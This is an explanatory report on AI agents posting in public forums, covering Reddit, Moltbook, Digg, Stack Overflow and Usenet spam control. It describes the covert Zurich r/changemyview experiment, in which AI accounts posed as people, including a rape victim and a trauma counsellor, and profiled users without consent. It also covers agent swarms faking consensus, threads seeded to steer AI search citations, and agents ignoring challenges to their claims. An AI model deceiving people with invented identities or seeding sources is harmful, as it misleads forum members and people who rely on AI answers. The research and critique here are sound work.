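# Governing AI Agents in Public Discussion Forums

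## How a public forum turns posts into shared knowledge

A public discussion forum is a website where people post questions, answers and comments that anyone can read. Reddit, one of the largest, hosts hundreds of thousands of separate communities (subreddits), each with its own topic and rules. People come to forums to talk, and over the years their answers, corrections and judgements accumulate into shared knowledge, which later readers find through search engines and AI systems draw on when they answer questions. Nobody edits this material as a whole, and how far readers can trust it depends on habits and software that developed when people did nearly all the posting.

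AI agents now post too. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting and replying, without a person approving each one. It is built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can stop it. Some of what agents write is good, but readers rely on a series of small inferences to decide whether to believe a post, and those inferences are no longer reliable when agents take part, even if the post is right.

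### The path of a post

Suppose a homeowner asks on a repair forum why a heat pump trips its circuit breaker on cold mornings. A new account replies that the crankcase heater, a small part that keeps the compressor's oil warm, has shorted out and needs replacing.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to open three accounts on each of 22 platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless test posts from each account. They rated the barrier to opening an account low or medium on 19 platforms, where an email address or phone number was usually enough. On 18 platforms, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Reddit was easy to join but harder to post on, because it required karma, the reputation points that users earn from other users' votes. An email address doesn't show that a person runs the account, though readers who see a username tend to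 assume so.

An agent needs very little help to take part in a forum. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Moltbook, a Reddit lookalike for AI agents. A user gives an agent a public instruction file that covers registration, then usually claims the agent as theirs in a social-media post. After that, the agent posts, comments, votes and checks the feed on a schedule. The user steers it mainly through a written description of its character and interests. Ordinary forums have no claiming step, so their readers can't trace an agent's account back to its operator.

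Readers also judge a post by its text. Three careful paragraphs that name a specific part suggest that the writer has worked on heat pumps. People treat effort as a sign of value. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, found that moderators do too. They interviewed 15 volunteers who moderate Reddit communities that restrict AI-generated content. One, from the history forum AskHistorians, called AI answers "truthy-seeming" because they often came with fake citations. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews in the summer of 2023, and a current one may well be right about the heater. But it can write three such paragraphs in seconds whether or not it is right, so length and polish are no longer good evidence that an answer is correct.

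Next, the forum's software ranks the reply, typically by time, votes or a mix of the two, which affects who sees it. Gilbert (2026), a researcher and AskHistorians moderator, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that Reddit's voting rewards early posts over good ones because posts collect more votes the longer they have been up. Agents can benefit from this because they can always post early.

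If the reply has ten upvotes, a reader concludes that ten people found it convincing. That is worth something only if they judged more or less separately. The "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgements, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out, and many accounts under one operator can fake it. There is a simple way to see how much is lost. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of AI judges that pick the better of two answers, and they used this formula for the number of independent judges a panel is really worth:

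n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. The main panel had ten judges and a ρ of about 0.21, so it was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or roughly 3.5, independent judges. Three frontier models from three different companies were far more accurate, but their mistakes overlapped more. With a ρ of 0.56, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

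Ten upvotes from accounts that run the same model on the same instructions would push ρ towards 1, so together they would count for little more than one independent vote. The numbers don't transfer exactly to a forum, and the formula measures independent information, not the chance that the majority is right. Human voters aren't fully independent either, since they often see the score before they vote. But agents can agree on the same mistake even when their operators have never heard of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average.

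Readers use the replies to a post to judge whether its answer is right. If nobody has objected, they assume the answer is correct, because someone who knew better would have objected to a wrong one. This assumption becomes less reliable as the number of posts grows but the number of knowledgeable people does not. If someone replies "That fixed it, thanks," readers also conclude that the person tried the fix and it worked, for example that they replaced a part in their heat pump and the breaker stopped tripping. An agent can post the same reply without having tried the repair.

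A post that survives seems to have passed some check. Moderation here means the rules, people and software that determine which posts stay, who sees them and who may post. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) gives the standard scholarly definition, the mechanisms that "structure participation in a community to facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse", and sorts them into four techniques. Moderators can exclude people, require money or time to take part, organise what readers see by deleting or promoting posts, and teach members the community's norms. Authors, readers, moderators and site owners have different roles, though one person may fill several.

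A post's presence on a forum has never reliably meant that someone checked its accuracy. Many moderators check a post against the rules and leave its truth to the replies; AskHistorians, which removes any answer that lacks depth, is unusually strict. The moderation itself may now be done by a language model. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that Reddit moderation runs on volunteers, user reports and keyword filters, and that Reddit has added an optional tool in which language models judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule. Moderators choose whether the tool flags or removes such posts. An agent can therefore write a post, and a language model can let it through, before any person has read it.

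Finally, the thread goes into the archive, where search engines and AI systems pick it up. Pew Research Center found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most frequently cited sources in Google's AI summaries in March 2025, together making up 15 percent of the sources listed. Reddit is cited so often because it is known as a place where people give unfiltered views, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). A reader of an AI summary sees the claim and a link, but not the votes, the objections or the age of the account.

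Liu and colleagues tested how easily a new claim gets from the web into AI search answers. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web, published articles about it on nine platforms (including Medium but not Reddit), and asked ten AI search services about it. Eight of the ten cited the articles within a week. Once a service had started citing them, on average 63 percent of its answers about the concept did so, and 32 percent repeated details that the researchers had planted. On a matter of opinion that other people had already written about, the figures fell to 19 and 3.5 percent. So a false claim spreads most easily on a topic nobody else has written about, such as a strange fault in an uncommon heat pump.

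Reuse also affects how many people write. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) compares Reddit communities that Google's AI summaries can cite with adult communities that they cannot. The summaries raised daily comments in the first group by 12 percent relative to the second. When Google later let users converse with the AI, most of that gain disappeared for content based on personal experience, which an agent can't supply first-hand. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents' posts may also end up in the training data of later models.

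### The cost asymmetry

Most of these failures have a common cause. Someone who knows heat pumps might need ten minutes to write the answer about the heater, and another expert might need ten minutes to check it. An agent cuts the writing time to almost nothing but leaves the checking time about the same. This gap is the cost asymmetry. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), which deals with open-source software projects, defines it as the cost of producing one more contribution falling faster than the cost of assessing it.

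Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible scientific paper used to serve as a rough filter, because few people would go to the trouble for something worthless. The effort of writing a forum answer did the same on a smaller scale. Ma adds that an author does the work of writing once, while every reader who wants to verify the result has to repeat the work of checking it. A community copes only as long as the time needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the hours its members can give.

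Agents increase the number of posts and comments. In five Moltbook communities over two weeks, Goyal and colleagues counted an average of 14.8 posts and comments per agent, against 2.3 per author in Reddit communities of the same names. These figures give some idea of how an account behaves when posting takes none of its owner's time, but they don't predict activity on a repair forum, because Moltbook is built for agents.

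Low-quality AI output can come from people making good-faith contributions, as Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) stress in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, an analysis of 1,154 posts in which software developers discussed such output. The hour a contributor saves becomes an hour of extra work for a reviewer. Honest writers are affected too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if readers can't verify who used AI, they have to treat every submission as possibly machine-made, so human work also takes more effort to review.

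Ma doubts that letting AI do the checking will be enough, partly because anyone can go on using a cheap, unreliable model however good the best ones become. The doubt seems stronger for research papers, with their long chains of reasoning, than for a short answer about a heat pump, which a good model might check cheaply and well. But an AI checker may miss the same errors the writer missed, as the correlated errors above suggest, and it cannot verify from the text alone whether the breaker stopped tripping.

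### Who, or what, is posting

"AI on forums" covers at least four situations, and a measure that suits one of them can be useless or unfair in another.

Declared service bots are the easiest kind of automated account to live with. They do a stated job for a community, such as reverting vandalism. Reddit now puts an [App] label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Readers know they are dealing with a bot, and the community knows which account to block if it misbehaves.

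The case of a person who posts with AI help is much less clear. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a language model then reworded or corrected, while AI-written text gets its wording mainly from the model, whoever posts it. An AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that a German historian who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it is using the tool in "a perfectly viable way". A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, rejected every use. Both positions make sense for their communities. In both cases, a person can answer questions about the post and can be hurt by a false accusation.

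An undeclared agent acting alone looks like an ordinary member. It may have a harmless purpose, or its operator may be building up karma for later use. This case is hard to distinguish from the previous one. Goyal and colleagues could not separate what Moltbook's agents did on their own from what their operators had them do.

The last situation is a group of agents under one operator. Each post may look fine by itself, so the relation between accounts is what matters. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes true swarms, whose agents share information and adapt to what happens with some autonomy, from automated botnets and invented personas, which people largely direct. Any of them can make one party look like many separate people, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

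### Three questions that get confused

Arguments about agents on forums often conflate whether a person is behind an account, whether a person wrote the text, and whether the text is true and useful.

Whether a person is behind an account, whether a person wrote the post, and whether the post is correct or useful are separate questions. A person can paste in correct AI-written text or write every word themselves and be wrong, and a service bot can be useful with no person writing anything. Reddit's policy treats the first two questions separately. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots with 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying the company wants "to confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Slashdot also notes that the policy allows people to use AI to write their posts, so an account that passes the check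 may still post only AI-written text.

Some researchers would deliberately leave the third question unanswered. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated, inauthentic accounts so that no central authority has to rule on what is true. That limit is sensible for a company that polices political speech, but a repair forum also has to judge whether answers are correct, because its readers came to find out what is wrong with the heat pump. Gilbert describes the result for volunteers, who used to evaluate expertise and now also have to evaluate whether a poster is human.

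| Measure | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Limits on volume | None of the three; they cap how much one account can add |
| Costs of posting | None directly; they make worthless posts less worth sending |
| Rules on AI-written text | Whether a person wrote the text, if posters obey |
| Approval of agents | Whether an account is an agent, and whose, if the operator applies |
| Disclosure | Whether an account is automated or a text AI-written, on the poster's word |
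| Detection of AI-written text | Whether a person wrote the text, as a probability |
| Detection of automated accounts and groups | Whether a person is behind an account, or one party behind several, as a probability |
| Proof of personhood | Whether a person is behind the account; nothing about who wrote the text |
| Human judgement of the post | Whether the text is true and useful, if the reader has the knowledge and the time |

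## What AI agents have done in forums, and the measured effects

### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-documented case of AI accounts passing as people comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider, so deltas provide a rough public record of who persuaded whom.

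Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView without telling the members or moderators. The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software picked new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each one to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, a separate model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third, the team further trained a model on old comments that had won deltas, the forum's award for changing someone's view, so that its replies would fit the community's style. In all three treatments, the software generated 16 candidate replies, a language model picked the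 best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes later.

A member of the team read and approved every comment before it went up, so these accounts weren't strictly AI agents. Surprisingly, the team still approved comments from accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The CMV Mod Team (2025) lists these accounts in *META*, the notice that told the community about the experiment.

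The programmer Simon Willison highlighted a tamer example on his blog, in which an account arguing about immigration invented a Hispanic wife, her parents' arrival from El Salvador and her aunts' voting habits. He also quoted the prompt that the team had planned to use. It ruled out lying about facts and real events, but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for guessing users' characteristics falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

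*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label all 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators later released, and checked samples of the labels by hand. In 42.9 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. Only 3.9 percent cited formal credentials. The accounts relied far more on invented personal experience, which people seeking practical help also look for in a reply. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, but they used different threads, so the comparison is loose.

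The draft gives these results for 478 posts. The team had commented on 1,061, but dropped the ones that later disappeared from the forum.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People replying directly to the poster | 2.7% | 2–3% |

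Replies personalised by profiling the posters did about one point better than generic ones, well within the margin of error, so the most intrusive part of the experiment had no measurable benefit. Training on successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive.

The large gap between the AI replies and the human ones is harder to interpret. Two days after the story broke, Willison pointed out that it might only mean that debaters who can invent a life story beat those who stick to their own, whether they are people or machines. The draft describes no treatment in which the models had to be truthful about themselves, and no group of people had permission to lie, so the design can't separate the two explanations. Each AI reply had also won a tournament against 15 rivals, while the human average includes replies written in a minute. The draft partly addresses this by comparing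 the accounts with experienced members who had at least 30 deltas, among whom the personalised replies would still have ranked in the 98th percentile. But over half the posts dropped out of the analysis, and a delta records only what a poster was willing to say in public at the time, so any change of view may not last.

Willison's objection is a good reason not to cite the study as proof that language models argue better than people. It matters less to a forum's moderators, because a covert agent can easily invent a past that no one on the forum can check. For moderators, the invention is part of what the agent can do. In the experiment, accounts with permission to lie about themselves won deltas several times as often as ordinary members did.

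Nobody in the community said they suspected the comments were AI-written, according to the draft, and the accounts collected over 10,000 karma. Reddit's own systems were more effective. The moderators listed 13 accounts as still active and wrote that Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms of service. Jaidka and Ahmed put the total at 34, so Reddit had apparently removed about 20. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment, so it had evidently removed the accounts one by one without recognizing that they were connected.

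The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the community on 26 April. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. Before the experiment, the faculty's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch reports that the researchers did not follow it.

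It took some work to establish who was responsible for the study, even though its operators had an ethics committee, an employer and a wish to disclose what they had done. A data-protection official told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university, the faculty or individual researchers had run it. A marketing firm running the same software would have had no reason to write to the moderators.

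### Digg's two months in the open

Digg is a link-sharing site where users vote on what others see, and in the 2000s it was bigger than Reddit. A rebuilt version opened to the public in January 2026 after several months of paid early access but shut down two months later, according to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026). On 13 March the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, replaced the site with a letter.

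In the letter, Mezzell puts much of the blame on automated accounts. 9to5Mac quotes him as writing that search-engine optimisation spammers, who try to push websites up the search results, noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Within hours the staff saw what he describes as sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) adds that these agents and accounts undermined the voting and engagement systems, so the company could no longer tell which votes and comments were real.

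Automated voting is close to fatal for a site like Digg. Votes decide what appears on the front page, and a young site has few of them. If a hundred people vote on a typical story, fifty automated votes can put a spammer's link at the top, but fifty would make little difference on a story with ten thousand votes. A new forum is therefore most vulnerable when it has the fewest members to help deal with the problem.

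Mezzell also blamed the company's failure to find product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted what it offered. *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026), a post on the blog disassociated, quotes him admitting that he underestimated how strongly existing platforms hold on to their users: network effects "aren't just a moat, they're a wall". His account deserves some suspicion, because it is more flattering for a company to say that bots overran it than that people stayed away. The two problems also reinforce each other, since a site with few real users is easy to swamp with spam, and a site full of spam doesn't attract more users. Digg's experience is good evidence that automated accounts arrive quickly wherever a link is worth money, but weak evidence that they caused the site to shut down.

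Digg kept a small core team and promised to come back, in the coming weeks by TechSpot (2026)'s account.

The motive Mezzell describes has since grown stronger. Marketers used to want links from trusted sites to raise their search rankings. Now that AI systems answer questions by citing forum threads, marketers may also want threads that recommend their products, because a chatbot may repeat the recommendation to people who never visit the forum. The test by Liu and colleagues suggests that this can work on obscure topics, though they planted their invented concept on publishing platforms rather than in forum threads. A seeded thread is also easy to make. For example, one account asks which supplement helps with sleep, and two others name the same brand. If a chatbot then passes on the recommendation, its user sees what looks like the opinion of several strangers.

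### How much of the text is AI-written

Mezzell wrote that AI agents and automated accounts now populate the internet "in meaningful part". Researchers have tried to estimate a related quantity, the share of text that is AI-written. They can do this because the text is public, even though they can't see whether a person or a program is behind each account.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector and ran it on about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it labelled AI-written rose from about 2 percent to 37 percent on Medium and 39 percent on Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent on Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of what the detector flagged then was probably human writing. Subtracting that early figure as a rough correction leaves a rise of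 just over one point on Reddit.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1 percent of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, then applied them to articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged over 5 percent of the new English articles. This estimate is better controlled than the one for Reddit because the error rate comes from the same kind of text. However, it covers only new articles, and most Wikipedia edits change existing pages.

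These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the sites because the detectors and text lengths differ, and detectors do worse on short texts, such as most Reddit comments. The average for all of Reddit can also be low even if a third of the posts in one community are AI-written. Both data sets end in 2024, before agents that post on their own became common, so a moderator can't infer much from the low Reddit figure about the situation at the end of 2026.

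Nor do the estimates count agents, since even a perfect detector would also flag text that people had pasted in from a chatbot.

### Fewer people asking on Stack Overflow

AI can also shrink a forum's shared knowledge without posting anything. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't need to ask the question in public, so nobody else can find the answer there.

In the standard study, *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs measured how activity on Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Activity was already declining before then, so they compared Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less: Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to it, and mathematics forums, because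 early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to those sites.

The true effect was probably larger than the measured one, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions. The site appears to have lost more than trivial questions from beginners. Experienced users cut back about as much as new ones did, and votes on the remaining posts showed no sign that their quality had improved.

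The number of new questions has kept falling since then, to a small fraction of its peak. The 25 percent estimate can't show how much of that whole fall is due to AI, because it covers only the first six months. The comparison behind it also no longer works, now that programmers nearly everywhere use capable models and those models are good at mathematics. Other causes are plausible. Many common questions already have an answer on the site, and newcomers had complained for years that moderators closed their questions too readily. These causes can explain a slow decline before 2022, but they explain less well the sudden break just after ChatGPT's release, which didn't happen on the comparison sites.

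Other forums may not follow the same pattern. Zhang and Cui found that Google's AI summaries at first increased commenting on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for experiences and opinions as well as facts. A chatbot is a closer substitute for a page that explains an error message than for the views of someone who has used the same heat pump for ten years.

### Do agents correct themselves?

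Objections improve a forum's answers only if someone addresses them. On Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, researchers can study what happens when someone objects to something an agent wrote.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, used three weeks of Moltbook data from early 2026 and matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar topics, such as philosophy and computer building. The Reddit comments mostly date from 2018 to 2021, before people could have written them with language models. The researchers searched both sites for challenges, meaning replies with phrases like "source?" or "that's wrong", and examined what came next.

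| What followed a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author came back | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The exchange ran to several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |

A language model also judged whether the author had returned to address the substance of the objection by clarifying, conceding or offering evidence. This happened in 34.4 percent of a sample of 500 challenges on Reddit and in 4 out of 1,005 on Moltbook.

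Part of the gap in reply rates comes from how challenges were identified. A language model checked the challenges that the phrase search had found and accepted about two thirds of those on Reddit but only 22 percent of those on Moltbook, so most of the supposed challenges that agents ignored were not challenges. Correcting for this cuts the difference from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. People on Reddit also often return to a thread whether or not anyone has challenged them. At the same depth in a thread, a challenge raised the chance that the commenter returned by only six percentage points over an ordinary reply. Much of the gap exists because people on Reddit hold conversations, whereas agents on Moltbook mostly post a comment under the original post and leave.

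The agents that don't come back seem able to respond to a challenge, judging by an experiment in the same paper. The researchers challenged four models and varied whether the model could see the text of the challenge, whether it received a notification and whether it could take more than one turn. When GPT-5.4 could see the challenge, 40.9 percent of its responses contained a phrase typical of a correction or clarification, such as "I meant" or "you're right". The figure was 7.8 percent when it saw no text, and about the same when it saw an unrelated comment of equal length. A notification helped some models but not others. An agent that checks a feed on a schedule may never load the reply that disputes its claim, and its operator could fix that with a few lines of code.

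Agents also tend not to dispute each other's judgements. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared threads on Moltbook with threads on PTT, a large human forum in Taiwan. All of them opened with gossip, defined broadly as praise or criticism of someone who isn't taking part. Someone disagreed in 65.1 percent of the human threads and 21.3 percent of the agent threads. Once one agent had agreed with the opening post, no later reply disputed it in 83.6 percent of cases, compared with 44.7 percent among people. The agent threads were shorter, which left less room for dissent, but the gap remained in a comparison of only the first few replies. The sample has only 61 agent threads, and the topics differ, since the people often discussed their partners and the agents mostly discussed other agents. The comparison also excludes nearly half of the agents' replies, which were spam,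 advertisements or deleted comments.

In both studies, a few accounts wrote most of the content. Goyal and colleagues found that the busiest 1 percent of Moltbook's agents wrote 47.7 percent of the content in five communities, while the top 1 percent of authors wrote 13.5 percent in the matching Reddit communities. One agent produced 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks. About a third of the agents were active in more than one of the five communities, compared with one in 200 people on Reddit. One badly written set of instructions can therefore affect several communities at once, and a few operators may be responsible for much of what looks like the behaviour of agents in general.

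That is one reason not to apply these percentages to a forum where agents and people mix. Another is that models vary so much. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, gave different models the same challenges from Reddit and Moltbook and recorded how often each declined to respond. Two successive versions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, differed by 28 percentage points on average, and by 50 points on posts from one Reddit community. A company's model update could therefore suddenly change how agents behave on a forum.

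Mixed forums also differ in who else takes part. People on a repair forum will press an agent for details, and an operator who wants to sell something has good reason to make the agent answer. But some evidence suggests that agents post and leave in forums with people too. The Zurich archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the accounts can have commented more than once in at most 17 of them. The team had built its software to write one reply to each post, so a member who asked one of those accounts a follow-up question would almost certainly have got no answer. Operators choose whether their agents follow up on what they post, and on present evidence few operators in either kind of forum have made them do so.

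### Harms shown and harms inferred

The clearest harm is deception. Members of r/changemyview spent time arguing with AI agents posing as people, sometimes about rape or racism, after software had gone through the members' posting histories without their consent. The released comments and the team's draft show this, and the harm doesn't depend on how persuasive the comments were. The forum's volunteer moderators also had to investigate, file a complaint and explain the affair to members.

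The fall in public questions on Stack Overflow is nearly as well established, at least for the first six months. It is a different problem, though, because people talking privately to chatbots caused it, and a forum that banned every agent could still lose its members that way.

Digg is the only source for the claim that large numbers of automated accounts arrived on its site, though there is no particular reason to doubt the company. The claim that these accounts destroyed the site is an inference, and so is the fear that covert agents can shift opinion on a large scale. The Zurich results are consistent with that fear, but nobody asked the posters a month later whether they still held their new views, and people who post on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side.

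The most serious harm to shared knowledge would be wrong answers piling up faster than people correct them. The Moltbook studies make this plausible, since errors will remain in a forum where posters ignore objections. But the studies counted replies without checking who was right, and an agent that never returns may have been correct the first time, just as a person who returns to argue may be defending a mistake. To settle the question, researchers would need to have experts grade a sample of answers from a working forum without knowing who wrote them, then check whether agents' errors stay up longer than everyone else's.

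## Limiting volume: how Usenet defined and removed spam

Usenet, a worldwide discussion system that began in 1980, was one of the first communities that had to deal with floods of machine-posted messages, long before language models existed. Its administrators agreed to identify spam by how many times someone had posted a message, regardless of its content. This rule helped a lot in the 1990s, but it depended on spam being repetitive, and a language model can word every message differently.

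### A network without an owner

Usenet looked a bit like Reddit to its readers. It had thousands of newsgroups, each devoted to a topic, where anyone could post or reply. But no company ran it. Universities, businesses and internet providers each kept their own server with its own copy of the newsgroups. When someone posted a message, their server stored it and sent it to neighbouring servers, which passed it on until nearly every server had it. An administrator could refuse any message on their own server but had no power over anyone else's.

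Each user's posts therefore used resources on every server. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3* (Zakon, 1998) reports Usenet traffic of about 73,000 messages and 157 megabytes a day in 1994, and about 132,000 messages and 586 megabytes a day in 1995.

Usenet users could send a message to several newsgroups in two ways. They could cross-post it, which sent one message with a list of groups attached. Each server stored that message once, and most reading software showed it to each person once. They could also post a separate copy to each group. Servers then stored every copy, and someone who followed twenty of those groups saw the message twenty times.

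On 18 January 1994, a system administrator at Andrews University posted a religious tract, "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon", separately to every newsgroup. Templeton recalls in *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* that it was especially irritating in quiet groups, where it was the only message of the day.

Three months later, the married lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their help with the US green card lottery, which anyone could enter by mailing a postcard. A programmer they hired wrote a script that posted the advertisement separately to 5,500 newsgroups, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Angry replies repeatedly crashed their provider's mail computer, and after three days the provider closed their account. The couple later claimed to have made over $100,000 from the advertisement, and they set up a company to advertise the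 same way for other people. Closing one account at a time was not going to be enough if a nearly free advertisement could earn that much.

### Counting copies

Usenet's administrators could agree that nobody should post the same thing hundreds of times. Banning advertising would have required them to agree on what counts as an advertisement, and on whether religious tracts and charity appeals deserved the same treatment. They were unlikely to manage that, because there were thousands of them and they had no obligations to each other.

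*Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) sets out the rule that emerged, which defined spam as excessive posting of substantively the same message, regardless of whether the message was abusive, off-topic or in a good cause. Anyone with access to a server could check this by counting messages. The rule also gave volunteers an answer to the charge of censorship. In *Cancel Messages* (1999), Tim Skirvin, who maintained several of Usenet's guides, compares removing spam to stopping someone from using a megaphone in the middle of the night. He also gives a legal reason. The best guess at the time was that US law allowed people to remove strangers' messages for their quantity but not for their content, though no court had tested this.

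Seth Breidbart supplied the arithmetic. For each copy of a message, take the square root of the number of newsgroups it went to, then add up the results:

BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, n₁ is the number of groups that received the first copy, n₂ the number that received the second, and so on.

| What someone posts | Calculation | Breidbart Index |
|---|---|---|
| One copy to 9 groups and one to 16 | 3 + 4 | 7 |
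| One copy to 25 groups | √25 | 5 |
| 25 copies, each to one group | 25 × 1 | 25 |
| The green card advertisement, 5,500 copies | 5,500 × 1 | 5,500 |

The square root lowered the score for cross-posting, which used less storage and annoyed fewer people than posting separate copies. One message cross-posted to 25 groups scored 5 points, while a separate copy in each group scored 25 in total.

Volunteers could remove a message once its index reached 20 within 45 days. A single copy could never reach that threshold, because it would have had to go to 400 groups and Usenet's software didn't allow that. Because the window was so long, a spammer's count didn't reset each day. Once a campaign had passed the threshold, volunteers could also remove further copies, unless the sender had clearly tried to stop.

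A public threshold also lets spammers know how much they can post without having it removed. The first major volunteer to remove spam, known by the pseudonym Cancelmoose, refused to name a number for that reason. The guidelines set a public threshold despite this risk, and they allowed plenty of annoying posts. An off-topic advertisement in three newsgroups, for example, was left to those groups to handle, and some of them set stricter limits.

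### How volunteers removed a message

Every Usenet message has a unique identifier. To delete a message, someone sends a cancel message, whose header contains the word "cancel" and the identifier of the original. The cancel message travels from server to server like any other post. Anderson (1996), in a guide to Linux networking, explains that servers forward it even if they haven't yet seen the original, because the original may be delayed. Each server that honours the request deletes its copy of the original.

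By convention, only the author of a message and the administrator of the author's own server were supposed to cancel it. But servers that checked cancel messages at all only compared the sender's address with the one on the original, and anyone could type in any address. The standard remedy for spam, even when nearly everybody approved of it, was therefore for a volunteer to forge a cancel message in the spammer's name.

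Responsible volunteers tried to be open about the forgery. They added a line naming the real sender, announced their actions in a public newsgroup and notified the poster. They also gave administrators a way to refuse the requests. Each message carries a list of the servers it has passed through, and a server rejects any message that already has its own name on the list, which prevents loops. The volunteers added a fictitious server called "cyberspam" to the list in their requests. An administrator who objected could set the server to treat "cyberspam" as one of its own names, so that it rejected those requests but still accepted other messages.

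Spam arrived too fast to remove by hand, so volunteers used cancelbots, programs that find messages matching a pattern and send a cancel message for each. Chris Lewis, a Canadian security consultant and the most prominent of these volunteers, told Wired in 1998 that he had removed 250,000 messages a month at his peak.

A program that deletes other people's posts can do a lot of damage. The most famous accident happened on 31 March 1993, before the big spam campaigns, when Richard Depew ran ARMM, a program meant to let moderators cancel rule-breaking posts after they had appeared. Because of a bug, it posted 200 messages in a row to news.admin.policy, the newsgroup for discussing how to run Usenet. As far as Templeton could find, this was the first time anyone called Usenet posts "spam". Skirvin attributes the bug to a simple spelling error and considers another accident worse, in which a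 misconfigured cancelbot deleted everything from Netcom, a large internet provider.

Other people misused cancel messages on purpose. In September 1996, unknown attackers cancelled tens of thousands of legitimate posts, and Lewis had to repost nearly all of them. Servers could not reliably distinguish his forged cancel messages from the attackers'. In some newsgroups, volunteers ran a bot that automatically reposted anything that was cancelled, including posts cancelled by other bots.

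Even a useful bot caused trouble if nobody took responsibility for it. By 1999 a program called Cosmo Roadkill was removing most of Usenet's spam, but it made mistakes, and Skirvin reports that its operator never responded to complaints.

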